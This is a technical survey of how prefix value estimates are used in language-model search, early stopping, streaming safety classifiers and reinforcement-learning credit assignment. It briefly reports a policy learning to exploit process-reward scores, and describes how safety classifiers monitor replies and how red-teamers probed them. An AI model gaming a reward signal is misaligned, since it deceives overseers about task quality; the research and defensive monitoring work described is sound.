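Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this premature pruning in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps only one prefix fails as soon as one non-viable prefix outscores all the viable ones, whereas a search that keeps w prefixes fails only when w non-viable prefixes do. A wider beam therefore helps but doesn't remove the problem, and similar prefixes often share the same scoring error. Their method keeps a set of prefixes that balances high scores against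 variety. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

Pruning can fail even when the values are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, here with 20 random bits, a text that starts with 1 always gets a reward of about 0.002. A text that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. The chance of ten 0s is about 0.001, so starting with 1 has twice the value. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 prefixes, it drops every prefix that starts with 0 and ends up with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling texts in proportion to probability times reward gives an average reward of at least 1/3. As with the mean rule in the previous section, the value doesn't account for what later guidance could achieve.

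### Where search falls behind repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling of solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter models. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution was correct. Beam search sampled eight candidate steps for each prefix it kept, so it generated far more text than repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions.

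When each method produced a single solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search guided by a PRM began more than 20 points ahead, but it had fallen behind by the time each method produced 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by an outcome-trained value model fell behind at only four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The table shows its lead over repeated sampling by difficulty for one of the generators, DeepSeekMath 7B.

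| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

According to Yu and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that search helps most on moderately hard problems, and the left-hand column fits that finding. With 32 solutions, search does worst on the hardest problems, where it was expected to be most useful.

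To find out why searches failed, the researchers sampled up to 16 endings from each candidate prefix and counted the prefix as workable if any ending was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, there was a step at which the value model discarded every workable prefix. These discards were mostly real mistakes. On MATH, the eight prefixes that the search kept had produced no correct answer in 128 endings.

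Choosing prefixes at random, with a mild preference for high scores, kept a workable prefix more often than taking the eight highest-scoring of 64. The improvement was 6.1 points on MATH, and 11.2 points on level 5 problems when those were left out of training. At the setting used, a prefix scored 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as one scored 0, so the choice was almost uniform. The highest-scoring prefixes probably resembled one another and shared mistakes. Sampling one ending per prefix and scoring the finished solution with the same value model also worked better than scoring the prefix.

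Coverage is the right measure when a program can check whether a result is correct, as with formal proofs. Without such a check, a system that has to return one answer gains less from extra samples, because it also has to pick the right one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that voting over independent samples would beat search by the same margin.

Newer methods limit the effect of a single overestimated prefix. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), each attempt proceeds separately, so a prefix with an inflated score can spoil its own attempt but can't displace the others. Within an attempt, the system proposes a next step and accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. After five rejections, it picks one of the five rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher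 scores. The system then chooses the answer by a vote across the attempts.

With generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, this method was more accurate on average than beam search and weighted voting. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that if the scores are exact, a step accepted before the fifth rejection follows the target distribution exactly. But even with the mildest guidance, the method rejected all five proposals at about 46% of steps, so it often used the approximate fallback.

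Wang and colleagues' Value-Guided Search, which beat majority voting, also keeps its solutions from competing with one another and makes only a few two-way choices within each one. This leaves much less room to choose candidates because their scores are mistakenly high than picking the top eight of 64 at every step does.

### Checks that reject only hopeless prefixes

A partial check is sound if it rejects a prefix only when no continuation can succeed. For example, if the task is to write a sentence without the letter "e", a program can reject any prefix that contains one. If the task is to write a balanced string of brackets, it can reject any prefix with a closing bracket that doesn't match the last open one. A system can apply a sound check at every token of a long text without losing a good prefix. A learned score may reject a good prefix even when the cutoff is low.

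A sound check doesn't measure how likely a passing prefix is to lead to text that satisfies the constraint. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and 50% of the continuations after one of them satisfy the constraint, compared with 0.1% after the other. The exact next-token rule would weight them 500 to 1, but both pass the check, so a system that only filters out forbidden tokens chooses them equally often. It can easily reach a prefix with few good continuations. In the experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues on avoiding "e", plain filtering produced a sentence about buying "hamburgars".

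VGB can use the same check if each permitted prefix is given the score α^(number of tokens left), which requires no trained value model. The experiments used α between 0.1 and 0.5. The odds of adding a token rather than deleting one are then the model's total probability for permitted tokens, divided by α. With α = 0.3, the walk moves forward 75% of the time if that total is 0.9, and moves back 86% of the time if it is only 0.05. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting sentences more coherent than the filtered ones across a broad range of α.

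Few such checks exist for ordinary reasoning. Because a model can retract a false statement, even a perfect error detector would not reliably show whether the final answer can still be right.

A sound check also does not prevent the system from accepting a bad finished text. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an incomplete program-based check can let through more false positives as the number of samples grows. For example, if each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a weak set of tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong programs will pass.

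## When can a partial score be used to stop a text midway?

A system that stops texts midway can end one that would have turned out well, or let one continue that will turn out badly. The best cutoff depends on what each error costs. Let A be the cost of losing a good text and B the cost of finishing a bad one. For a text with value V, stopping costs VA on average and continuing costs (1 − V)B, so stopping is cheaper when

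V < B/(A + B).

If losing a success costs nine times as much as finishing a failure, the system should stop texts with a value below 0.1.

Safety classifiers predict harm instead of success, so they stop a text when the score is high. Because harmful replies are rare, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier stops every harmful reply and 0.1% of harmless ones. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, it stops about ten harmless replies for every harmful one.

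### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A system that checks a text at every token has many chances to stop it by mistake. If each check has a 0.01% chance of wrongly stopping a good text, and the checks are independent, the system will stop 9.5% of good 1,000-token texts (1 − 0.9999^1000 = 0.095).

Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token and tend to get similar scores. If the scores moved together in blocks of 20 tokens, there would be only 50 independent checks, and the system would wrongly stop 0.5% of good texts.

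Correlation also makes smoothing less effective. A common form stops a text only after two consecutive flags. If errors were independent, this would reduce the loss from 9.5% to 0.001%, but if half of all false flags are followed by another, it reduces the loss only from 4.9% to 2.5%.

Smoothing can also miss short texts. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never stop a very short harmful reply. Their safety classifier stops a reply as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70, so only weaker evidence needs confirmation.

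Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured the effect of repeated checking with WildGuard, a safety classifier built to judge complete replies. WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 on their test set when it judged complete replies. When they ran it after every sentence and counted any flag as a stop, it stopped 45% of the safe replies. Some of these false alarms probably happened because WildGuard wasn't designed to judge unfinished text, and not just because it checked each reply many times.

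### One cutoff for the whole text

Developers can avoid modelling the correlation by measuring false alarms over whole texts. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) takes a set of successful attempts and records the worst score each one reached. It then sets a cutoff that only a small share of these worst scores would cross. With the paper's settings, guaranteeing at most 10% false alarms requires at least 49 successful attempts, and guaranteeing at most 0.05% would require about 22,000.

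Calibration doesn't provide the same guarantee. Suppose a system has the exact value of every prefix and stops an attempt whenever the value falls below 0.1. Fewer than 10% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, however often the system checks. But on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the system stops every attempt at the start and loses all the successes.

To catch more failures at a given false-alarm rate, Sadhuka and colleagues combine the scores so far into one measure of evidence. If g is the estimated chance of success given those scores and π is the overall success rate, the measure is

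M = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)].

M is how many times more likely the scores are in a failed attempt than in a successful one. For example, if half of all attempts succeed and an attempt's scores give it a 10% chance of success, M is 9. With exact probabilities, M behaves in successful attempts like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with 1 unit. By Ville's inequality, at most one gambler in 20 ever reaches 20 units, however long they play, so a cutoff of 20 would stop at most 5% of successful attempts. But the probabilities are only estimates, so the researchers set the cutoff from the highest M that each successful attempt reached.

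The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Stopping rule | Successful attempts stopped | Failed attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Cutoff on the worst raw score | 12% | 36% |
| Cutoff on the highest M | 31% | 78% |

Stopping early saved a modest number of tokens. On MATH problems, Sadhuka and colleagues' method used 84% of the usual tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left accuracy at 48%. On their best dataset, the method kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

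### Stopping to save computation

Stopping a good attempt by mistake does less harm when many attempts at the same task compete, because the system needs only one good attempt to survive. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses this to speed up choosing the best of many replies. The system starts more replies than the processor's memory could hold if they all ran to the end. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished replies, and the system drops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the remaining replies are complete.

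In one example with 1,000 replies, the reply with the highest final score also scored fairly high after 256 tokens. Stopping every reply that scored lower at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens, but that cutoff is known only after the replies are finished. In the full experiments, Speculative Rejection on one processor reached rewards that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match in similar time. Reward models trained on complete replies can score prefixes inaccurately, but dropping the weakest replies requires only a rough ranking. Ranking each reply against others to the same prompt also keeps the system from abandoning hard prompts.

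A system working on a single answer has no other attempts to fall back on. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) studied models that alternate between searching a document collection and reasoning about the results. After each round, the researchers made the model answer and compared its answer with the correct one. Most rounds hardly changed the answer's quality, and the improvements usually came early.

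They then trained small models to predict the current answer's quality and how much the latest round had improved it. The system stops if both predictions are high. If both are low after an earlier round looked good, it stops and returns the earlier answer. One choice of cutoffs reduced the average number of rounds by 10.89%, from 3.21 to 2.86, and kept 97.60% of the answer quality. Limiting every question to the same number of rounds gave a worse trade-off between rounds and quality.

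The predictions were only moderately accurate. For the system used in the stopping test, their correlation with the true values was at best 0.44 for quality and 0.32 for improvement. The quality score measures how good the answer would be if the model stopped now, but the decision to stop depends on how much later rounds would add. The system uses the latest improvement as a rough guide to later gains, but a round that finds nothing may come just before one that finds the missing fact.

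*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) notes that one early false positive also prevents the system from reaching later rounds. Its stopping policy reduced the number of searches on a final test set while keeping the loss of accuracy within two percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance. They don't consider it established that stopping early is safe. The average loss can be small even if stopping early ruins many answers, as long as it improves others.

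### Predicting how much text is left

The value of continuing also depends on how many tokens remain. An attempt with a 30% chance of success and 500 tokens left yields 0.6 expected successes per 1,000 tokens, while one with a 50% chance and 5,000 tokens left yields only 0.1.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a value head to predict the remaining length at every token. If L tokens remain, the target is

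G = −(1 − γ^L),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, the target is −0.10 when 100 tokens remain, −0.63 when 1,000 remain and −0.99 when 5,000 remain. Every finished text provides these targets without any grading, and the formula keeps very long texts from dominating the training.

The formula L = log(1 + G)/log γ converts a prediction back into a number of tokens, but the result is usually lower than the average remaining length. Suppose a text is equally likely to need 100 or 5,000 more tokens. Its average G is −0.544, which converts to 785 tokens, but the average remaining length is 2,550. A developer who used the converted figure to reserve memory would often reserve too little.

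For one 7-billion-parameter generator, the average relative error was 26.9% for predictions from the prompt and 15.1% for predictions from unfinished replies. An earlier method had errors of 32.6% and 26.7%, respectively.

The predictions can also steer a model towards shorter answers, which can avoid the need to cut them off. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model steered to an average of about 200 tokens solved 63% of problems, compared with 6% when a fixed limit cut its answers to the same average length. The fixed limit is a weak comparison because every answer it cut off counted as wrong. However, steering also worked better than asking the model to stay within a budget or making the end token more likely.

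Steering a model toward shorter answers doesn't necessarily save time. Running the length model at every token made generation take 4.55 times as long. Skipping it when the generator was confident about the next token reduced this to 1.90 times. At that speed per token, steering would have to shorten the text by almost half to take no longer than generation without it.

### Judging a reply while it is being written

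Chatbots usually show users a reply as they write it, so a safety check at the end may come too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for monitoring replies during generation. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which the developers use to generate training examples. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply.

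The reply classifier is a language model with a value head. At each token, it predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful. In training, the target for each prediction is the complete reply's label. If the score passes a cutoff, the system stops the reply.

Training also accounts for repeated checking. The prediction at each token starts as that token's own score and is gradually replaced by the highest score so far, which can't fall, just as a stopped reply can't resume. A single falsely high score in a harmless reply therefore increases the loss at every later token. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a learning signal.

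An early classifier prototype that prioritised security would have been impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An improved version, tested with rules for chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attempts to obtain restricted information, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

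*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which judges the reply together with the prompt in two stages. A probe monitors the chatbot's internal states at every token. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms led only to extra computation.

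This system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Whether it improves refusals is less clear. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% from 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for their version of the older design and 0.038% for the single large classifier. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would have found about four, so some of the difference could be luck.

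Qwen3Guard, an openly available safety classifier, has a streaming version with separate heads for the prompt and the reply. The reply head labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). To locate where a training reply becomes unsafe, the developers sample continuations from its prefixes and find the earliest one from which most continuations are unsafe. A language model then confirms the location. In use, the system waits for two consecutive unsafe labels before acting.

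Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a classifier called StreamGuard in *Predict, Don't React* to predict the average harmfulness of possible continuations. Each training target comes from 16 continuations generated by a fixed mix of four language models, which may not include the chatbot being monitored. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions on 813 unsafe replies. "On time" means before the end of the sentence in which the harm begins.

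| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

On a separate set of harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, Qwen3Guard had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and StreamGuard 4.5%.

### When the harm or merit comes at the end

These tests provide little evidence about late harm, because the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the 813 replies. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes the same bias toward early harm in other test data. SingProbe's developers built a benchmark that places long safe passages before the harm, along with versions that stay safe throughout.

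Training data can have the same bias. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, only 2.2% of unsafe replies began with any safe text. The classifier learned to rely mostly on the prompt rather than the reply. Given a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

They then added matched pairs of replies in which about half of the unsafe replies started safely. Because they generated the safe and harmful parts separately, they knew where the label should change. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because they designed the new data using errors on the same benchmarks. An earlier attempt had raised accuracy on matched pairs to 88% but improved the benchmark average by only 0.16 points. In that attempt, different models had written the safe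 and unsafe replies, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the models' styles.

Even with good data, copying a reply's final label to its prefixes can give a harmless opening too high a score. If two training replies share an opening and only one becomes harmful, the classifier learns to score that opening at 0.5, although it rarely leads to harm in real traffic.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in a reply in proportion to e^z, where z is the average. A position with z = −4 then has about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with z = 4. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for treating the opening of a harmful reply as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply. As a result, the score measures whether harm has appeared more than it predicts whether harm will appear.

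Detecting harm only when it appears leaves little time to stop it. Yu and colleagues therefore hold back each sentence until their classifier has checked it, and the chatbot writes the next sentence during the check. Across five benchmarks, the classifier flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and 7.41% of safe replies at some point. The 90.5% counts only early flags, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects harm that begins later.

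Stopping texts by their partial scores doesn't help when what makes a text good appears only at the end. Suppose a proof depends on an idea that the model finds in 5% of attempts, with no earlier sign of which attempts will find it. Every attempt has a value of 0.05 until the idea appears, so a cutoff applied before then stops either all of them (at 0.1, for example) or none (at 0.04).

A stopping rule's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because nobody sees how the stopped texts would have ended. Developers can estimate what share of flagged texts would have been good by letting a random sample of them finish. If 4 out of 50 succeed, the estimate is 8%. For safety classifiers, developers can do this without showing the finished texts to users.

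## How do prefix values assign credit in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights so that texts with high rewards become more likely. The aim is to raise the average reward J, which is the sum of every possible text's probability times its reward. Nobody can compute that sum, but samples are enough to estimate which change to the weights would increase it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the estimate from two facts. The slope of a probability p equals p times the slope of log p, which turns the slope of J into an average over texts that the model writes. The log-probability of a text is also the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result is the *policy gradient*:

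∇J = E[R × Σ ∇log π(token | prefix)],

where ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the text. Each term ∇log π(token | prefix) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. Training therefore samples an answer and pushes up the probability of all its tokens in proportion to R.

The same R multiplies every token's update, however long the answer is. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model whose answers could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, with a reward computed only from the finished answer. If a single token decides whether a 10,000-token answer succeeds, the update still pushes all 10,000 tokens equally hard. Over enough samples the pushes on the other 9,999 average out to zero, but until then they are noise. Working out which tokens were responsible for the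 reward is the *credit assignment* problem.

Replacing R with each token's advantage solves this problem in principle. The average update stays the same, and the 9,999 tokens that made no difference have an advantage of zero. But advantages depend on prefix values, which the critic has to estimate.

### Computing advantages from prediction errors

Let V̂(s) be the critic's estimate for prefix s. The one-step prediction error of a token is

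δ = r + V̂(next prefix) − V̂(prefix),

where r is zero for every token but the last, whose r is the outcome reward. The finished text has no future reward, so its V̂ counts as zero. If the critic is exact, δ is the token's advantage.

*Generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE, comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds the later prediction errors to the token's own, with shrinking weights:

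Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a wrong answer has three steps, each treated as one token. The prompt has value 0.5, the first step raises it to 0.9, the second lowers it to 0.1, and the third ends the answer with a reward of 0. The prediction errors are 0.4, −0.8 and −0.1. Credit is easiest to compute backwards from the last step. With λ = 0.5, the third step gets −0.1, the second gets −0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.85, and the first gets 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.85) = −0.025.

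| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.5 to 0.9) | +0.40 | −0.025 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Second (0.9 to 0.1) | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.895 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Third (0.1 to 0) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1 |

With λ = 1, all the predictions between the current prefix and the end cancel, and the advantage is R − V̂(prefix). The good first step gets −0.5 because this answer failed. But 90% of the answers that begin with it succeed, and in those it gets +0.5. Its average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as with λ = 0, but estimating that average accurately takes more samples.

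The last column shows GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token of an answer the same advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The figures in the table assume that half the group is correct, so the rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its tokens get +3.9 and the tokens of the others get −0.26. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Whenever the answer is wrong, GRPO gives the good first step the same negative score as the bad second one, and relies on other answers to offset this.

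### Why a wrong baseline adds noise but no bias

Let b(s) be any number that depends only on the prefix. Subtracting it from the reward changes the average update at that prefix by

−b(s) × Σ π(token | s) ∇log π(token | s) = −b(s) × Σ ∇π(token | s) = −b(s) × ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities of the next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the slope of their sum is zero.

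For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one adjustable number controls the choice. Sampling the first token raises that number by 0.1b, and sampling the second lowers it by 0.9b. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1b − 0.1 × 0.9b = 0.

Subtracting a baseline removes noise. If every answer to an easy question earns a reward of 1, the plain policy gradient still raises the probability of whichever tokens the model happened to sample, and subtracting a baseline of 1 prevents this.

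With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V̂(s), and V̂(s) depends only on the prefix. A bad critic therefore makes updates noisier but leaves their average correct. At a prefix with value 0.5, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with an exact critic. If the critic outputs 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41, so training needs very roughly 1.6 times as many samples for the same precision.

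The proof requires the critic to make its prediction before training on the answer's outcome, and it covers only the plain policy gradient. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that usually uses the critic, reuses each batch of answers for several updates and stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set amount, typically 20%. This limit can add its own bias.

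GRPO's group mean isn't quite a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the answer it is compared with. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) counts this as a source of bias. It would be harmless if GRPO didn't also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, since it only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, or 15/16 for a group of 16 answers. The division has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all the answers get right or nearly all get wrong.

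### How λ below 1 lets the critic's errors in

For a token with n more tokens after it, the GAE formula can be rearranged as

Aₜ = (1 − λ) × [V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V̂(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR − V̂(sₜ).

Errors in the last term, V̂(sₜ), average out by the proof above, but errors in the predictions in the square brackets don't, because those predictions come after the token and can depend on it. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and lead to true values of 0.6 and 0.5, but the critic outputs 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. With λ = 0, training favours the worse token, and does so more reliably with more samples.

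Some of a critic's errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. For example, if its predictions for a problem are 0.3 too high at every prefix, the 0.3 disappears everywhere except at the end of the text. Credit therefore depends mostly on whether the critic can distinguish between possible continuations of the same prefix. When λ = 0, a critic that gives them all the same score assigns none of them any credit, though it isn't misleading.

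For a token n tokens before the end, the actual reward has weight λⁿ. With the common setting of λ = 0.95, this weight is only 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end, so in a long reasoning text nearly all the credit comes from the critic.

### Replacing the critic with rollouts

Most reinforcement learning environments can only restart from the beginning, but a language model can continue from any prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to test how much a better value estimate helps. Their method, VinePPO, keeps PPO but replaces the critic's prediction with a Monte Carlo value from nine rollouts started at the end of each reasoning step. The change in this value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in the step. The model does not train directly on the rollouts.

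In one example, the model is given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and has to find g(4). It sets out to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. That step gets −0.6, and the correct arithmetic that follows gets zero. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although neither is a mistake or an insight. Sampling noise could explain much of these two values, since two estimates from nine rollouts each can differ by about 0.24 by chance.

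VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared its critic's predictions with averages over 256 rollouts. Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, was high, at 70% to 90%. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic did little better than chance at picking the one with the highest value for most of training on MATH. A critic can explain much of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, which can also produce a high overall AUC.

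The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where the text resembles the training data less. Rollout estimates became more accurate there, because little of the answer remains that could change the outcome.

The researchers tuned PPO carefully and found that λ = 1 worked best, so by the no-bias proof, the critic's mistakes should have hurt mainly by adding noise. That noise alone slowed training considerably. VinePPO needed a ninth as many training steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH with the small model, and about a third as many with the large one.

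Each VinePPO training step took longer than a PPO step, at 380 seconds instead of 80 for the small model and 583 instead of 312 for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.5 times faster with the large one. But these answers had at most 1,024 tokens, and the number of tokens generated in rollouts grows with the square of the answer's length. If a 30,000-token answer were split into 50-token segments, nine rollouts from each segment would require 81 million tokens.

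### The case against critics

A critic is usually as large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a critic trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes of memory. GRPO doesn't need this memory because it doesn't train a critic.

DeepSeek also argued that the critic's task is too hard, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer. This argument appears in the supplement to the journal version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It is weakened by the fact that a prefix's value already accounts for later corrections. But frequent revision does make the differences between prefixes smaller, and small differences are hard to learn from noisy outcomes.

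In DeepSeek's experiment on MATH, PPO's performance depended heavily on λ. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly caught up with λ = 1. One would expect this from a critic whose errors differ between continuations. DeepSeek concluded that PPO wasn't worth the extra tuning and memory.

While developing R1, DeepSeek had also tried two more ambitious uses of partial scores. One was a process reward model, but it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the scores when they were used as rewards. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search.

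The other method was Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaGo. A value model guided the search, the resulting answers trained both the policy and the value model, and the cycle repeated. There are far more possible continuations of a text than moves in a game of chess, so the developers limited how many branches each prefix could have, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a value model precise enough to keep improving from round to round. According to the supplement, these failures don't mean the methods can't work. They are poor evidence about critics in PPO, because a search acts on every score directly, while PPO with λ = 1 uses the score only as a baseline.

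In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that they showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and said he expected value functions to become useful, if they weren't already. He gave the example of a model that works on one approach to a maths problem for a thousand steps and concludes that it is unpromising. A value function could then penalise the choice of that approach before the model reaches a final answer.

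Learning before the text is finished requires λ below 1, so it works only if the critic is right that the approach has failed. Sutskever offered no experiment, and later in the interview he conceded that anything done with a value function can be done without one, "just more slowly". This is consistent with the mathematics, since a perfect critic and no critic lead to the same average update.

### Making a critic work on long answers

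In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths. With ordinary PPO, its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The final reward did not depend on length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

They traced it to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. Reward models tend to give unfinished replies low scores, so the copied critic predicts values that are too low early in an answer and raises them as the answer nears completion. The prediction errors are then positive on average even when the answer isn't improving. In their measurements, advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens.

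This could shorten answers. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success if it continues reasoning and a 30% chance if it answers now. The critic scores the prefix at 0.1 because it is unfinished, and each further token of reasoning raises the score by 0.001. With λ = 0.95, a token that continues the reasoning gets an advantage of about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. Answering now earns the actual reward, which averages 0.3, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore favours answering now, even though this lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

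Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), makes two changes. The first, value pretraining, trains the critic before the policy starts to learn. The critic trains on answers from the fixed starting policy, with the final reward as the target for every token. With this change, the answers no longer collapsed in length. The second change is to use separate λ settings for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the outcome reaches the earliest tokens undiminished. The policy's advantages use a slightly lower λ, such as 0.95, to reduce noise.

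The researchers also offer a proof that the critic's λ can differ from the policy's without adding bias. It holds for the value subtracted at the current prefix. It doesn't remove errors in the later predictions, which still affect the policy whenever its own λ is below 1. Their experiments suggest that this is a price worth paying if the critic is good enough. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy on AIME was:

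| λ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

DeepSeek and Kazemnejad et al. had found that λ = 1 worked best for ordinary PPO. The results are compatible, because it is better to rely on the actual reward when the critic is poor, while a better critic's estimates reduce noise by enough to outweigh their bias.

VC-PPO's headline result, a rise on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares runs limited to about 8,000 tokens with runs limited to about 16,000. At the shorter limit, VC-PPO raised accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%, while GRPO reached 35.8%. At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% in the main comparison and GRPO scored 38.9%. On graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

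In April 2025, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method. They set the policy's λ according to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights in the GAE sum add up to about 5% of the answer's length, so the window grows in proportion to the answer. VAPO also adds several techniques unrelated to the critic, including a looser limit on how far a token's probability may rise and extra training to imitate correct answers.

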